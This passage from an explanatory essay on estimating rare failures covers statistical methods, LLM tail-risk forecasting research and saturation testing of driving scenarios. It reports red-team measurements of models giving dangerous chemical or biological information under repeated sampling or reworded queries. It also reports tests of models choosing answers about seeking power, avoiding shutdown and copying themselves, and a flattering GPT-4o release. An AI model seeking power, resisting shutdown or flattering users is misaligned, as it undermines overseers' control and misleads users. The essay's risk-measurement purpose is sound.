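This is because an observation removed from the sample at random is new to the rest only if it was the sole example of its kind, and the team's next observation is about as likely to be new to the full sample.

In the second world, about 99 kinds of surprise appear exactly once in a million uses. The estimate is therefore about 99 surprises of unseen kinds per million uses, out of 100 surprises in total, so nearly all of the risk lies in kinds the team hasn't seen. In the first world, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is close to zero, and so is the estimate.

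Capture-recapture uses two independent lists to estimate how many kinds of failure are missing from both. Good-Turing estimates how often the missing kinds will occur, which is closer to what a team wants to know, and it needs only one sample with a count for each kind.

The estimated share of further failures that will be of a new kind depends on how the team groups the failures it has seen. The estimate is 100% if every failure counts as its own kind and zero if they all count as "wrong answer". A sensible rule is to treat failures as one kind if a single fix would remove them. The estimate also ignores severity, so a new kind of spelling mistake counts as much as a new way to give a patient the wrong dose.

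### Forecasting the worst query

Both tools count failures and ignore near misses. A language model offers more information because its answers vary at random. It may refuse a request for dangerous instructions 9,999 times and answer it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, call the chance of an answer the query's elicitation probability. They use the probabilities of the queries they test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

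The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in a small test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters at full scale, such as one query in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all. On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries have a failure probability p of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of three quarters, so the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000. For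 the worst in 100,000, it is about one in 2,400.

The main experiments studied whether models would give information about 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. A model generated 100,000 queries for each topic. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence or a keyword in it.

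They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The baseline for comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
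|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set keyword probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of the sentence appearing at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest chance of choosing a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. The last row looks much better partly because its probabilities were high to begin with, which leaves less room for error on this scale. Jones and colleagues report that forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that covers the same forecasts as the average of 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually good but occasionally useless. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

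A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The team sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecast's average error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the test set would remain the worst. In cases where no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later one did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time, while the test set alone would have given none.

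There are two reasons not to treat such a forecast as a bound on the remainder. The first is that the experiments extended the line across at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking would take billions of queries.

Somebody also has to choose which behaviour to measure. The method covers queries that nobody wrote down, but only for that behaviour. OpenAI could not have used it to foresee the flattering version of GPT-4o unless the company had first scored answers for flattery.

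### Cheaper estimates and forecasts that were too low

Sampling thousands of answers per query takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. It then weights each answer by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the altered model. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals.

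Testing each query only once can miss most of the queries that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a query can also raise the chance of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

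Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions were close, but this is weak evidence about new kinds of questions. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions, used a random 30% for the estimate and tested on the rest. The test set was therefore only about 2.3 times as large as the sample, and for nearly every query in it, the sample contained another rewording of the same question.

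*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the straight-line forecast on real users' messages marked as toxic in the WildChat collection, measuring the chance that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

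They show mathematically how this can happen. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while ten billion real prompts contain about 100. However the line is drawn, it then describes only the ordinary prompts. This is the situation in Koopman's second world. A forecast built from near misses avoids this problem only if the ordinary and rare prompts lie on the same smooth curve.

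Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small sample and a large remainder, forecast one from the other, and train the model to reduce the error. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 held-out sets. This is robust design with a different target, which is to make the product's behaviour under noise predictable. The gains apply to prompts of the kinds used in training, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

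It is hard to settle how far to trust any such line by collecting more data, because a team doesn't have the cases that would test it. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this difficulty as inherent and predicts that no single method will be best everywhere.

### When driving data stop producing new scenarios

Developers of automated vehicles face a formal version of the same question. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes a requirement to demonstrate that "the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria". One approach is to sort recorded driving into classes and check whether new classes have stopped appearing, a point researchers call saturation.

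*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving, about 1,100 hours, into scenario classes. Under one way of grouping them, 97% of the possible classes had appeared after about 59,409 segments. The single missing class did not appear in the remaining 54,000 or so. By the 3/n rule, it could still occur as often as once in every 38,000 segments, or about once in 370 hours of driving, and a large fleet drives that long every day. This bound is optimistic because neighbouring segments of one drive aren't independent.

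Another grouping produced 175 classes, 15 of which contained three quarters of the segments. Koopman worries about this uneven pattern, although a rare class is not necessarily dangerous. The number of classes seen exactly once would be a better guide to what is missing than the percentage covered.

A team can also calculate how much data it needs to see every category of scenario. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a method by Hauer and colleagues that treats each scenario as a ball drawn from an urn, with one colour for each category. If a category makes up one scenario in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing it. If there are 100 categories that rare, it needs about 76,000 for the same chance of seeing them all. But the team doesn't know how rare the rarest category is, so it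 has to assume a figure.

All these counts depend on the labels. Software that sorts driving by speed, lane and number of pedestrians will assign a pedestrian in an unusual costume to a class that already has many examples. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) therefore separates coverage from completeness. A database can cover everything its developers looked for while the recordings lack something important, such as the paths of some road users. Saturation then shows that new recordings have stopped adding classes under the existing labels, but the road may still present many conditions that those labels don't capture.

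### When future use differs from the sample

The 3/n limit, the Good-Turing estimate, the tail forecast and the saturation curve all assume that future use comes from the same distribution as the sample. That is a large assumption for a product whose users, attackers and software keep changing.

New users are the simplest case. The chatbot with 3,000 clean conversations has a failure-rate limit of 0.1%. If people with a different purpose later make up 5% of its traffic, and it fails 10% of their requests, the overall failure rate can reach 0.6%, six times the limit, even though the original calculation was correct. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the change can be much harder to notice. In their construction, two sets of inputs are almost identical overall, but adding two high-risk inputs per million can make the worst case in a million worse by any amount. When they drew the sample only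 from the mildest family of password attacks and tested on the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

Adversaries search for queries that cause failures instead of sampling at random. A working query that turns up once in a billion random attempts is harmless among ordinary users, but an adversary who finds it can use it every day and post it online. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt to the model, and leave changes in the kind of query to later work.

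Each software update changes the product. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) warns that every update could invalidate earlier experience, perhaps every week. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was adding in late 2025, one version would need more than two and a half years to collect 275 million miles. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, he agrees that even 300 million miles without a death are not enough when the software changes.

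However, discarding all earlier experience after a small update would be too strict. Most of the car's behaviour stays the same, and OpenAI's replays of old conversations suggest that people's requests didn't change drastically between releases. But a single update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so it is hard to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

### What a bad estimate tells a team

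These problems mostly make the estimates understate the risk. New users and attackers tend to cause failures that the sample lacks, so a bad result is more reliable than a good one, which may not last.

Suppose a company tries out an assistant for 100,000 uses and finds 40 failures, 30 of which are the only example of their kind. From a spreadsheet of these bug reports, the company can work out the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that a use will produce a kind of failure not yet seen, which is 30 in 100,000, or 0.03%. If it expects ten million uses a month after release, it should prepare for about 3,000 failures a month of kinds that aren't on its list, even if it fixes everything the trial found and the new users behave like the old ones. That may be acceptable for an assistant that suggests recipes, but it is a good reason to hold the release of one that advises on drug doses.

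Estimates can also guide a gradual release. After n uses without a failure, a next stage of 10n uses should produce at most about 30 failures on average, at the same 95% confidence, so the company can choose a stage small enough that it can handle the likely failures. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method in a similar way after release, tracking the highest elicitation probability so far to measure how close a model is to misbehaving. Because the sample then comes from current users, it goes out of date more slowly than one collected before release.
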